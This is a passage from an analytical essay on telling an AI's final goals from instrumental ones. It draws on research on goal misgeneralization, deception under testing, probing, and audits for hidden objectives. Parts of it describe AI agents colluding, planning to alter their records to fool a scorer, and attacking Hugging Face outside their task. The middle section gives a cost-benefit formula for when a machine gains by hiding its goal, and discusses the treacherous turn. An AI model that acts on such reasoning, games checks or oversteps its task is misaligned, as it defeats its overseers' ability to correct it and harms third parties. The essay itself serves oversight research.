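where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a physical constant. Halving the temperature therefore halves the cost. Because the universe is getting colder, they argued, a civilisation that saved its energy until the distant future could do about 10^30 times as much computing with it. On this view, the product of the fifth stage could be a store for a calculation that will not begin for an immense time.

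Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that this assumes a computer can get rid of its disorder only by releasing heat into the cold background of space. Today's universe is full of things that are far from maximum disorder, and a computer can transfer its own disorder to them. Each bit of order it uses up this way lets it erase one bit, much as the machine in the toy universe gained one unit of energy for each cell it burned. Colder surroundings don't improve that rate, so the computer would gain nothing by waiting.

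Their reply removes one reason for leaving a stockpile untouched, but it doesn't show that a machine whose goal is to calculate would start at once. If its stores don't degrade, the machine may lose little by first collecting matter that the expansion of the universe or a rival would later put out of reach. Observers should therefore not assume that a stockpile is the machine's final goal just because it has sat unused for a million years.

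## What behaviour would separate an end from a means?

A stockpile left untouched for a million years looks the same whether the machine wants it for its own sake or is saving it for something else. But the machine would respond differently in the two cases if the stockpile lost its use, or if somebody delivered an identical one. Observers who know what responses to look for can therefore learn more from changes like these than from another million years of waiting.

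### Reward, value and intention

One way to separate ends from means uses the difference between reward and value. The worth of one more computer to the machine has two parts:

worth = r + u,

where r is the reward for having the computer and u is the extra reward that the computer will help to earn later. If r is zero, the computer is purely a means. If u is zero, it is purely an end. Many things are both, as food is for people who enjoy eating.

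Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, describes the same dependence using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which means that some things are necessary only for achieving a certain end. A machine needs smelters if it is to produce copper, and would no longer need them if it stopped pursuing copper.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, distinguish the outcomes an agent intends from the side effects of its actions. They ask whether the agent would still prefer its action if another action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would not burn the garage, so he intended to get the money. He would still light the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway,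 so he did not intend to destroy it, even though he knew that he would.

Suppose a machine reshaping a planet plans to mine a forested ore field, where a disease is about to kill every tree. If the machine would still dig there, the loss of the forest is a side effect of the mine. If it would stop digging once somebody delivered the ore, it was digging to get the ore.

This definition does not separate ends from means, because it counts every useful step as intended. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee, which intends to get beans, run the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off. Observers can order these outcomes by guaranteeing them one at a time. If the robot already has beans, it goes straight to the espresso machine. If the coffee is already on the table, it has nothing left to do. An outcome is a means if guaranteeing it leaves the agent with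 more steps in the same task, and a candidate for the end if it leaves none. An agent with several ends would still pursue the others.

Ward and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana" and added that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". Once the user had said "monkey", the model began steering the conversation towards "banana". In a simpler version without the "monkey" condition, it stopped steering when the user mentioned a banana but carried on when the user suggested an apple. These were demonstrations rather than measurements. The researchers had given the model its goal, but someone who hadn't seen the instructions could have worked out from the replies that "monkey" was a step towards "banana".

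Observers can use this method without knowing the agent's goal, because they only have to see whether the agent changes its behaviour once an outcome is fixed. Ward and colleagues prove that the method gives the same answer as their original definition if the agent always responds to changes in the best possible way and switches plans only when that makes it strictly better off. A superintelligence probably comes closer to meeting the first condition than GPT-4 did.

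The method can go wrong when a guarantee also changes something else. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user about explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have connected the text with the explosive until the user named it, or that the name may have led the model to give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, a machine that wanted computers might destroy a million of them that strangers delivered to the planet because it suspected a trap.

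### Five tests

Suppose the machine's computers plan its mines, and observers want to know whether the computers are an end or only a means to making copper. Four of the tests below make u very small and leave r unchanged. In the fifth, observers guarantee the machine its computers and see what work continues.

| Test | If the computers are an end | If they are a means to copper |
|---|---|---|
| Remove their use, for example by exhausting the ore | It goes on building and repairing them | It abandons them or breaks them up |
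| Guarantee them | It drops the work that led to them, and nothing takes its place | It stops building them and goes on mining |
| Supply more than it can use | It keeps the surplus and may add to it | It leaves the surplus idle or melts it down |
| Offer a trade against copper | It gives up copper even for computers that it cannot use | It gives up copper only for computers that will produce more copper |
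| Watch what it makes when future capability no longer matters | It turns its remaining metal into computers | It puts its remaining metal on the heap |

A trade can also measure how much the machine values something as an end. Suppose one more computer would improve the mines enough to yield five extra tonnes of copper over its lifetime, and the machine will give up as much as seven tonnes to get it. Then the power supply shrinks permanently, so a new computer would never run. If the machine will still give up as much as two tonnes for a new computer, it values the computer at two tonnes for its own sake, and the other five came from the computer's use. If it will give up nothing, it values computers only as a means.

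The last test works because a means takes time to produce more of the end than it uses up. Suppose that building a computer takes 60 kilograms of copper that nobody can recover, and that the computer lets the mines produce ten more kilograms a year. Replacing the copper then takes six years. Suppose also that the machine knows its star will destroy the planet on a certain date, and that it can't get anything away. If it wants copper, it will stop building computers six years before that date, whereas if it wants computers, it will build them until the last day and may use the heap of copper to make them.

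Observers who relied on only one of these tests would misread some goals. If the machine's goal is to have exactly a million computers, it will refuse a surplus, just as it would if computers were a means. If its goal is to calculate, the computers are a means, but it will keep them running long after the mines have closed. Observers should therefore check whether the computers have power as well as whether they are still standing.

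Observers would also find it difficult to be sure that u is zero. A careful planner may keep spare computers in case it needs them later, and a superintelligence may know of uses the observers have not imagined. The tests work best on specialised equipment. A drill that can cut only one kind of rock has no obvious use once that rock is gone, so a machine that keeps making such drills probably wants them for their own sake or is following a habit.

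### Keys that open nothing

Arghal and colleagues found that a language model sometimes took a detour for a useless key. The model picked up the key in every run where a locked door blocked the route, compared with 17% of runs with no door, so whether it picked up a key depended mostly on whether the key was useful.

The remaining 17% is harder to interpret. A model that navigated badly would also have made some of its mistakes in the direction of the key, and the model picked up the key automatically whenever it entered the key's square. But Arghal and colleagues also built grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them. In those grids, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

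Equal routes make a very sensitive test because collecting the key takes no extra effort. A perfect planner that wanted keys even slightly would always take the route with the key, while one that didn't want them would have no reason to prefer it. A rate of 67.3% looks more like a weak preference in an unreliable planner than a firm desire. The equivalent test for a superintelligence would be a choice between two equally good building sites, one of which also contained something the AI could not use.

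Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a stronger case of a means that behaved like an end, in an agent of the kind Thorstad describes. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so at least half of the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

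During training, when keys are scarce, an agent that wants keys is hard to tell apart from one that wants chests, because both hurry to the next key and both do well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the same game to separate the two goals. With three keys and ten chests, rewarding keys as well as chests makes little difference to the best way to play. With ten keys and three chests, the extra reward usually makes it worth taking long detours to collect every key. Keys that the agent can't reach don't change the best way to play under either goal, so the planet's observers would learn nothing from a surplus on a distant moon unless the machine could get there.

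Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys as a goal partly because keys came up more often than the reward for opening chests. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. Fourie also allows for goals that arise from accidents of training and circumstance and are not needed for the builders' intended end.

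If the machine on the planet learned its goal through training, its builders may have rewarded it only for calculations and still have produced a machine whose goal is to have computers. Observers who saw it hoard idle computers would be right about its goal, but wrong if they concluded that its builders had intended it. Greater intelligence would help the machine recognise that most of its computers do nothing, but would not give it a reason to stop hoarding them if having them was its goal.

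In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a game in which the player runs to the right, past obstacles, to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Ward and colleagues point out that the agent kept running even when the coin was directly in front of it, so the coin could not fully explain its route.

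The agent might instead have wanted to reach the wall at the end of the level, or simply to move right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. But the part of the system that estimated the value of each position gave its highest estimates at the wall, so it had learned a different goal from the part that chose the agent's moves. Observers of the planet could likewise watch what the machine does when a boundary where it stopped is opened. If its mines end at the foot of a mountain range and a landslide opens a pass, they can see whether it keeps mining on the other side, and so whether it had wanted only to fill the plain or had been unable to go further.

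### How a factory comes to look like the purpose

Observers can also mistake a means for an end when the machine itself does not. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how with a three-state example. They consider AI assistants that learn what people want by watching their choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may love vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't distinguish these motives can't determine whether to cook more vegetables or look for healthier ice cream.

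Translated to the planet, the three states are:

- Searching. The machine looks for a rare ore and earns nothing. Each year it has a chance ε of finding some, in which case it has a factory the next year. Otherwise it is still searching.
- Factory. This costs one point a year. The machine can go on to the product, which it will then certainly have the next year, or keep the factory standing idle for another year.
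- Product. The machine earns M points for a finished batch. The ore is then used up, and the next year it is searching again.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full cycle takes 17 years on average: 15 of searching, one with the factory and one with the product. The machine earns 20 points and pays one, so its average is

ε(M − 1) ÷ (1 + 2ε) = 19/17,

or about 1.12 points a year, and it can't do better. If it stayed at the factory forever, it would average −1, the worst result possible.

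The value of each state is how much better off the machine is there than at the start of a search. Having the product puts it 20 points ahead, but the year this takes replaces an average year worth 1.12 points, so the advantage is about 18.9. From the factory, the next reward takes another year and another point to reach, so the factory is worth about 16.8.

| State | Reward | Value compared with searching |
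|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0 | 0 |
| Factory | −1 | 16.8 |
| Product | 20 | 18.9 |

Observers who judge the machine's goal by how hard it works to reach each state are measuring the values in the right-hand column. By that standard, the factory would count as a goal nearly as much as the product, although the machine would skip the factory if it could. If the observers mistook these values for rewards, they would calculate that a machine at the factory should stay there and earn 16.8 points a year. Going round the full cycle would seem to earn only about 2.1.

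Even a small error can be enough. Suppose the observers get every reward right except the factory's, which they put at 1.3 instead of −1. They will expect the machine to earn 1.3 points a year by staying at the factory and only 1.25 by going round the cycle. Mixing the two columns as 87% reward and 13% value has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

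More evidence of the same kind doesn't correct the mistake. Marklund and colleagues consider a common way of learning rewards from people's choices, in which the learner is given comparisons between single steps and treats each choice as a judgement about immediate reward. If the choices depend on what people expect to follow, the learner mistakes the value of each state, up to a constant, for the reward, even with unlimited data.

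They also describe an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to play the game Montezuma's Revenge from rewards estimated in this way. The player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The estimated rewards gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, so the agent climbed there and stayed. Potential shaping would have avoided this by taking the credit away while the agent waited.

Marklund and colleagues expect mistaking a means for an end to cause problems when rewarding states are hard to revisit and valuable but unrewarding ones are easy to stay in. A planet with scarce ore and durable factories fits this description. The observers can avoid this mistake by asking where a machine with the proposed goal would stop. In the example, the real machine leaves the factory every time, so anyone who watches it complete one cycle can rule out the factory as its main purpose. But if a cycle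 takes ten thousand years, observers who arrive while the factory is being built won't have seen the machine leave.

### What a free experimenter could learn

Observers could tell an end from a means if they could redesign the machine's environment at will. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a procedure that finds an agent's reward for every state, as precisely as the experimenter likes.

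The procedure begins by confining the machine to pairs of states. For example, it might choose between a planet covered in copper and a planet covered in computers, each of which it could keep forever or exchange for the other. Neither leads to a third state, so the computers can't help to make copper, and the machine's choice depends only on reward. Each round can compare many separate pairs at once, which halves the number of possible favourites. With 1,024 states, ten rounds are enough to find the favourite, and a similar search finds the state the machine likes least.

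The experimenter then measures rewards by offering gambles between the best and worst states, just as gambles between heaps of different sizes measured utility. If a machine on a planet of computers is indifferent between staying there forever and a gamble with a 30% chance of copper and a 70% chance of bare rock, the reward for computers lies 30% of the way from the reward for rock to the reward for copper. The experimenter can find this point by halving the possible range with each gamble, so ten gambles narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The experimenter can do this for all the states at the same time.

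The result is exact only up to scale and shift, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can rule out the possibility that the agent wants nothing.

The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in every world and that its rewards stay the same from one world to the next. The rewards must also depend only on states and not on the moves between them, which excludes potential shaping. The experimenter must know every possible state and how each world works, and must be able to see what the agent would do everywhere. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents based on language models. A superintelligence might act optimally, but nobody could list every state of a planet.

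Amin and Singh also consider a weaker experimenter, who can only put up walls in a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x, and one such route passes through a square y. The agent may care only about x, or it may like y as well. The experimenter can rearrange the walls to compare the two rewards by how far the agent will go for each. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, then y has some reward of its own, though less than x has.

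They tested this on simulated grids of 100 squares, with one square worth ten points, five worth one point each and the rest worth nothing. When they used only one maze for each agent, even their best method misjudged at least one square by more than five points on average. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to narrow down the reward, and aims to predict what an agent will do in new tasks. Most earlier methods aimed only to reproduce observed behaviour. The planet's observers have the more ambitious aim of predicting what the machine will do next.

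### Accidents and shortages

Observers can't put up walls on the planet, but natural events will sometimes change the machine's choices in similar ways. A shortage is the closest to a trade, because the machine must give up one thing to keep another. Suppose dust from an eruption halves the power supply, and the machine can run either its copper smelters or its computers. If it runs only the computers for centuries, with no mines left to plan and no sign that the dust will clear, calculation looks more like the end than copper does.

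The observers would learn much less from a brief shortage. The machine might keep the computers on for a week because they are harder to restart than the smelters, whatever it wants in the long run. The observers should also look for shortages of materials that two candidate ends both need. If computers and the product both require gold, and the gold is running out, how the machine uses each tonne shows which one it would rather have more of. But it may put gold into computers because they will find more gold, so its choice is stronger evidence when there is no more gold to find.

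An accident can leave the machine with no use for something, or with more of it than it needs. If lava permanently buries half the mines, the computers that planned those mines become surplus. Observers can then see whether the machine moves the computers to other work, melts them down or keeps building more. Melting them down would be good evidence that they were a means. Observers would learn very little if the machine moved them, because a general-purpose computer can nearly always do something else.

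If a machine is smelting copper and piling it up, a meteorite of nearly pure copper might save it several years of work. If the machine adds the meteorite to the heap unchanged, the smelting was a means to copper. If it grinds up the meteorite and smelts it anyway, it may care about how the copper is made, or the product may need an ingredient that the meteorite lacks. Natural events can supply only simple things like copper, so observers would need a visitor or a rival to supply a working computer before they could run the same test on a machine that builds computers.

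Deposits also lie at different distances and depths, which act something like Amin and Singh's walls. The observers can record how far the machine will tunnel for copper and for a metal that only computers use. On its own, this measures only how much the machine values each metal, so it could lead to the same mistake as the three-state example. The observers need to compare the distances before and after an accident makes extra computers useless.

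Accidents are harder to interpret than experiments because they change several things at once. The dust from an eruption cuts the machine's power but also cools the planet, and the machine may be responding to the cold. Several small accidents in different regions would help to separate the effects of cold from those of darkness. The machine will also have prepared for many accidents, perhaps with reserves so large that an eruption doesn't force it to choose. The most useful events are those that exhaust its reserves, and observers may wait a long time for one.

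### Ends that never show a last stage

Some goals may have no final stage, so observers may not be able to use what seems the most natural test, which is to see what the machine finally makes. Suppose the machine can put its metal into factories, which double the total amount every century, or onto a heap, where the metal stays. If it moves everything to the heap after n centuries, the heap will be 2ⁿ times as large as if it had done so today, and waiting another century would always double it again. A machine that cares only about how large the heap eventually becomes, and has no deadline, therefore has no best time to start the heap, but if it waits forever, it never makes one.

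Growth must stop when the machine runs out of matter it can reach, but that might take far longer than anyone could watch. Until then, a machine whose end is copper might build only factories and probes. If it discounts the future, its choice depends on how its discount rate compares with its growth rate. For example, if building first would double the copper it could make in a century, it should start stockpiling at once if it values a tonne next century at less than half a tonne now, and keep building if it values it at more.

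The machine has already begun its heap, so the observers can ask what it is giving up to make it. If the heap contains only material that the factories and probes couldn't use, the machine loses nothing by piling it up, and the heap may be waste. If the machine uses refined metal that its next probes need, and launches fewer of them as a result, it is giving up some of its future expansion for a larger heap now. That is the best evidence the fifth stage could offer that the heap is an end, though it might still be a reserve against some danger.

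An end may also be an activity that leaves no product. If the machine's end is to calculate for as long as it can, the computers of the third stage already serve it, and observers will see no later product that reveals it. A machine in the three-state example also never reaches a last stage, because it goes back to searching after every batch.

The observers might learn more from a small part of the machine that will soon stop working. Suppose one of its probes breaks down near a barren rock, too far away to be rescued and with only a few years of power left. Anything it builds purely as a means to later work will be wasted. If the probe shares the machine's goal and spends its last power turning the rock into the same product that is heaped on the planet, the product is probably an end. The observers should check whether the probe's transmitter still works, because a probe that can send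 home what it learns may still be useful to the rest of the machine.

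## What if the machine hides its purpose, and does looking inside it help?

A dying probe that nobody can rescue has little reason to disguise its goal, but the rest of the machine may have a good reason. If it suspects that somebody might interfere, it may do better for a while by acting as if it had a different goal, and then even a well-chosen test could mislead the observers.

### When hiding pays

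Let p be the amount by which revealing the goal would raise the chance of interference, L the machine's loss if somebody does interfere, and c what it gives up by acting like a machine with another end. Hiding pays while

p × L > c.

Suppose the machine would lose 100 points if observers interfered and 2 points by disguising its goal. Let p be the probability that observers would interfere only if they knew the goal. The machine should then hide its goal whenever p is above 2%. If the disguise would fool observers only half the time, it would prevent half the expected loss, so the threshold would rise to 4%. If observers would attack any machine that had seized a planet, whatever its goal, p is zero and the machine gains nothing by hiding.

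At first c is tiny, because a machine whose goal is copper and one whose goal is digits of pi dig nearly the same mines. c rises when the two goals begin to require different actions, because a copper machine posing as a pi machine must use energy on calculations it doesn't need. Meanwhile p probably falls as the machine builds defences and sends probes elsewhere. If p is 50% and c is 0.1 when the first mines open, the machine should hide its goal. If p has fallen to 1% and c has risen to 5 by the time the probes leave, it should stop hiding it. Observers can therefore infer less from the machine's behaviour while they can still intervene than they can afterwards.

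Bostrom calls the moment when such a machine drops the pretence the "treacherous turn". The machine cooperates while it is weak, because people could correct it or switch it off, and pursues its own ends once it is strong enough to resist. He was mainly warning people who test a machine while it is weak and treat its good behaviour as evidence of good goals. If a patient machine with bad goals would behave just as well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the good behaviour is no evidence either way.

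From a distance, a treacherous turn might look like a change of goal. But if the machine had opened copper mines centuries earlier and hardly used them, that would suggest it had wanted copper all along.

By the fifth stage the machine has its defences and probes, so the heap is more likely to reflect the machine's real goal than anything that came before it. The heap could still be a decoy if the machine is guarding against somebody stronger than the observers. Suppose the heap uses up resources worth 40 points to a machine with any other goal, and that machine would lose 100 points from interference. The decoy then makes sense only if it lowers the chance of interference by more than 40 percentage points. A heap of waste would use up almost nothing of value, so it could make sense as a decoy even if it lowered that chance only slightly.

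### What finite tests can't settle

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, worked out what testers can learn about a system that reacts to being tested. A system can react this way without any understanding, as long as its behaviour depends on some signal that tends to accompany tests, such as the wording of the instructions.

The result rests on three assumptions:

- The testers see the system in only a finite set of situations.
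- Its behaviour may depend on a signal that goes with being tested.
- At least two possible objectives would produce identical behaviour in all the tested situations and different behaviour somewhere else.

If all three hold, no test confined to those situations can show which of the two objectives the system has, which is another case of non-identifiability. Both objectives give every response in the test the same probability, so they also give every possible set of results the same probability.

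The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. The practical question is whether such a pair of objectives is plausible, and it is much more plausible if the system can recognise tests. Testers can still rule out every objective that would have become apparent during the test, and they may have other reasons to think one of the remaining objectives more likely. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as a conditional limit and says that behavioural tests remain useful for finding faults.

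He illustrated it with simulated agents that had to cross a grid containing deadly lava. In the test layouts, the bridge always had guardrails. In ordinary use, it had them only half the time. One agent always avoided the lava, while another took the safe path when it saw guardrails and a risky shortcut when it didn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In ordinary use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

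A system might also behave badly outside the tests because it had come to rely on the guardrails. Researchers can't tell from the test results alone whether a system has this weakness or is deliberately switching its behavior. Observers who saw the machine behave differently on the far side of its planet would have the same problem, because it might be hiding its purpose or just responding to different rock.

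Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to answer "refuse" when its instructions announced a test and "comply" when they announced ordinary use. It did so every time on new questions. But when he reworded the announcements without changing their meaning, it gave the right answer in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, mostly because it stopped giving either answer. The model had learned to react to certain words. The experiment shows that a system can switch its behaviour in this way, but a superintelligence would presumably still recognise a test if the announcement were reworded.

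How far behaviour can differ depends on how well the system can tell when it is being tested. If tests and ordinary use are equally common, then

V ≤ √(2I).

Here V is the largest possible difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action, and I is the information the signal carries about the setting, measured with natural logarithms. If the machine guesses whether anyone is watching and is right 60% of the time, I is about 0.02, so V can't exceed about 0.2. If it then sabotages passing probes 10% of the time when somebody is watching, it does so at most 30% of the time when nobody is. If its guesses are always right, the formula sets no useful limit, so the observers have good reason to hide their telescopes.

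### Agents that hid from a check nobody ran

Santos-Grueiro cites research in which existing language models changed their behaviour during tests, sometimes by performing worse than they could. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents when many of them started to cheat together, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

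METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 records of what AI agents had done for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It reports that the agents believed an automated scorer would read these records and fail them if they had reached the answer in the wrong way. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their records, or around 50% by some looser counts. About 7% did alter something, though every alteration the investigators found was a small trial. In the cases they saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer and never mentioned fooling people.

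OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and passed. A machine on a distant planet might likewise disguise its work from observers who don't exist, perhaps long before real ones arrive.

These percentages come from an unusual group of agents. All of them had found an unauthorised way to message one another, and those that had looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. There was also no comparison group of agents that expected nobody to check, so the figures show how often these agents thought about deceiving a scorer, but not how much expecting to be scored changed what they did.

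### Reading a map from the inside

A realist who thinks of a goal as an inner cause would tell the observers to stop watching the machine and look inside it. Arghal and colleagues tried something like this with the language model that sometimes made a detour for a useless key. They recorded its activations, the numbers that pass through a model as it works, and trained small classifiers called probes to infer from them what was on each square of the grid.

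The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. A simpler kind got only 39% right on grids where the best one got 76%, which suggests that the model stores the layout in a complicated form. The best probe found the agent and the goal square more reliably than the walls, but it often marked neighbouring squares as well. Its single best guess for either was, on average, less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. The probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had written out its reasoning.

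Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against the decoded map and found that about 82% were the best available on that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right if the map had been accurate. This kind of check could help observers of a planet, because a machine that drills for a century under a barren ridge may not seem to be after ore when it is, but has a faulty survey. However, the real grid accounted for the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, so the probe had probably recovered only a rough copy of what the model used.

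A second kind of probe was designed to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. Using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, it predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in at most 7.3% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. It predicted these longer sequences best from activations recorded before the model had reasoned. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning may shift the model's focus from the whole route to the next step.

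None of this work uncovered an unknown goal, because the researchers had told the model which square to reach and trained the probe to recognise that square. A burglar and a night guard may both have memorised the same floor plan, with the safe marked on it. Reading the plan in their minds would show that both knew where the safe was, but not which one wanted to open it. A list of the burglar's next ten steps would reveal more, but those steps might only take him to the fuse box, on his way to the safe.

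Information that a probe can read may not control what the system does. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, had no effect.

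In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same model on a grid with a key and a locked door. Before the model reasoned, they could use probes to tell without error whether it was holding the key and whether the door was open. They also tried to estimate from the activations how much it valued each state, by finding the values that best explained its moves. Those values predicted new moves 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Facts about the grid were therefore much easier to recover than preferences, although the method for estimating preferences looked only one step ahead and a better one might do more. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall was in the way and then chose to walk into it.

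### Can a probe find a goal at all?

Rajcic and Søgaard object that two systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different internal mechanisms, and that a single system might contain several mechanisms that do the same job. A probe that finds one of them may miss the others. A probe would also miss any part of a goal that lies outside the system, as in their example of the mouse that looks only for something yellow.

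They tested part of this by training up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell which task a network had learned from its weights (the numbers set by training). Both simple and more complicated classifiers did no better than chance. They concluded that goals are not directly encoded.

I think this experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal in the sense that heaping copper is. The classifier also had only the raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity while it worked on a particular grid, and did recover something. As Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, a different classifier might also have succeeded. Their objection about different mechanisms is more serious for observers of the planet. Researchers need many examples with known answers to train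 a probe. Arghal and colleagues trained their second probe on 3,000 journeys. To train a probe for goals, the observers would need machines like this one with known and different goals, but they have only one machine, and its goal is what they want to discover.

### Searching for an objective that researchers planted

Researchers can get around that difficulty by giving a model a secret objective and testing whether others can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how people scored it and to conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model with various tools, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that a concealed objective can be discovered, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often.

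Two of the tools in that study had the model write outside its usual role of answering a user. One asked it to write the user's next message. The other gave it the beginning of an ordinary text, outside any conversation, and let it continue. A model that has learned to conceal information when it answers questions may still reveal it in other kinds of text.

Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI investigators, which can repeat the search any number of times. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right, and ran the search 16 times for each model and set of tools.

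The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with its best tool, which used a second AI system to write many different openings for the model to continue. That tool needed no access to the model's insides. Tools that looked inside the model helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the models that were easiest to investigate, but made the investigator slightly less successful than it was with conversation alone for the models with the stronger training against confession.

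How well a model kept its secret depended heavily on how it was trained. The models that were hardest to investigate had learned the behaviour from example conversations, without reading any description of it, and had also received the stronger training against confession. Investigations of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. If this pattern extends to more capable systems, looking inside a machine would help least when the machine had practised hiding its purpose.

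Sometimes a tool found the right clue and the investigator missed its meaning. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing answers that worked only for the examples used to check them. A tool that looks for recognisable concepts in a model's activations found concepts related to competitive programming and its input formats. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never the question that would have exposed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. The planet's observers would also be short of hypotheses, because they have to write their own list of possible goals.

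Many of the 14 secrets were habits, such as flattery, which are simpler than goals. The researchers also added each secret through brief extra training, which they warn may leave clearer traces than a goal would if it developed along with everything else in the model. Real hidden goals could therefore be harder to find than these secrets were.

### What did the attackers of Hugging Face want?

Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had to work out the agents' motive without a planted answer to check against. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, though an obvious explanation is that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test. The choice of target could fit either motive, because records of other attempts at the test might contain both solutions and clues about the scoring.

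Better evidence came from what the agents already had. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible, so there was no genuine solution to steal. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be beaten in the intended way. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had also found a general way to produce the code that counted as a correct answer, but they held back because they expected the scorer to ask how they had got it. As a version of the earlier tests, this guaranteed the agents the answers, and they carried on anyway, as we would expect if they lacked something other than the answers.

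The investigators could also trace the attack back to joint projects that had been running for days to fool the scorer, and the agents' written reasoning connected the two. Activity declined after the agents found nothing useful about the scoring. But a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time, for reasons METR could not determine, so the decline is weaker evidence than it looks.

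Different agents may have had different motives. One of the main organisers hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the programs it was supposed to break into, so that the agents could swap those programs for easier ones. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, though its record ends soon afterwards. Many agents joined in although they recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task. They thought the group's research would be useful and were generally inclined to help one another. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in some situations, but METR did not examine whether that explained their behaviour.

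The investigators had much better evidence than behaviour alone because the records included the agents' raw reasoning. Agents that wanted to alter the record of their actions showed no similar interest in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer with full access could have read both. This makes the reasoning more credible as evidence of motive. METR suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

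Written reasoning can still be an imperfect guide to a choice. When Okcu and colleagues interrupted their model at various points in its reasoning and made it choose, its preferred move had usually settled about halfway through. When the text explicitly stated a decision, the preference had nearly always settled first, typically more than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier. But the text also influenced the choice. When they gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its choice tended to follow that reasoning, whereas editing its activations had only a limited effect. They tested a small model on a simple grid, and nobody knows whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked the same way.

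METR called its answers preliminary and said it was less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. The records were so long that its three investigators, who had six days on OpenAI's premises, left most of the reading to AI agents. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The investigators found no lies in the analysis but weren't sure they would have noticed any. They couldn't question the model behind the other 95% because OpenAI had closed off access to it. I think their account of the motive is probably right, mainly because the attacking agents already had the answers, and that fact doesn't depend on a subtle interpretation of their reasoning.

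### What distant observers would have to do without

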